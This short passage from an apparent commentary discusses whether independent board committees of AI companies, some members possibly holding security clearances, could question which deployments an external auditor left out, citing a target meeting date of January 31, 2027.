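The independent board committees might be able to do more than the auditors if some members have clearances. The companies "will aim" to have the committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. At that meeting, even an uncleared member could ask which deployments the auditor had left out and whether any independent director had seen them.
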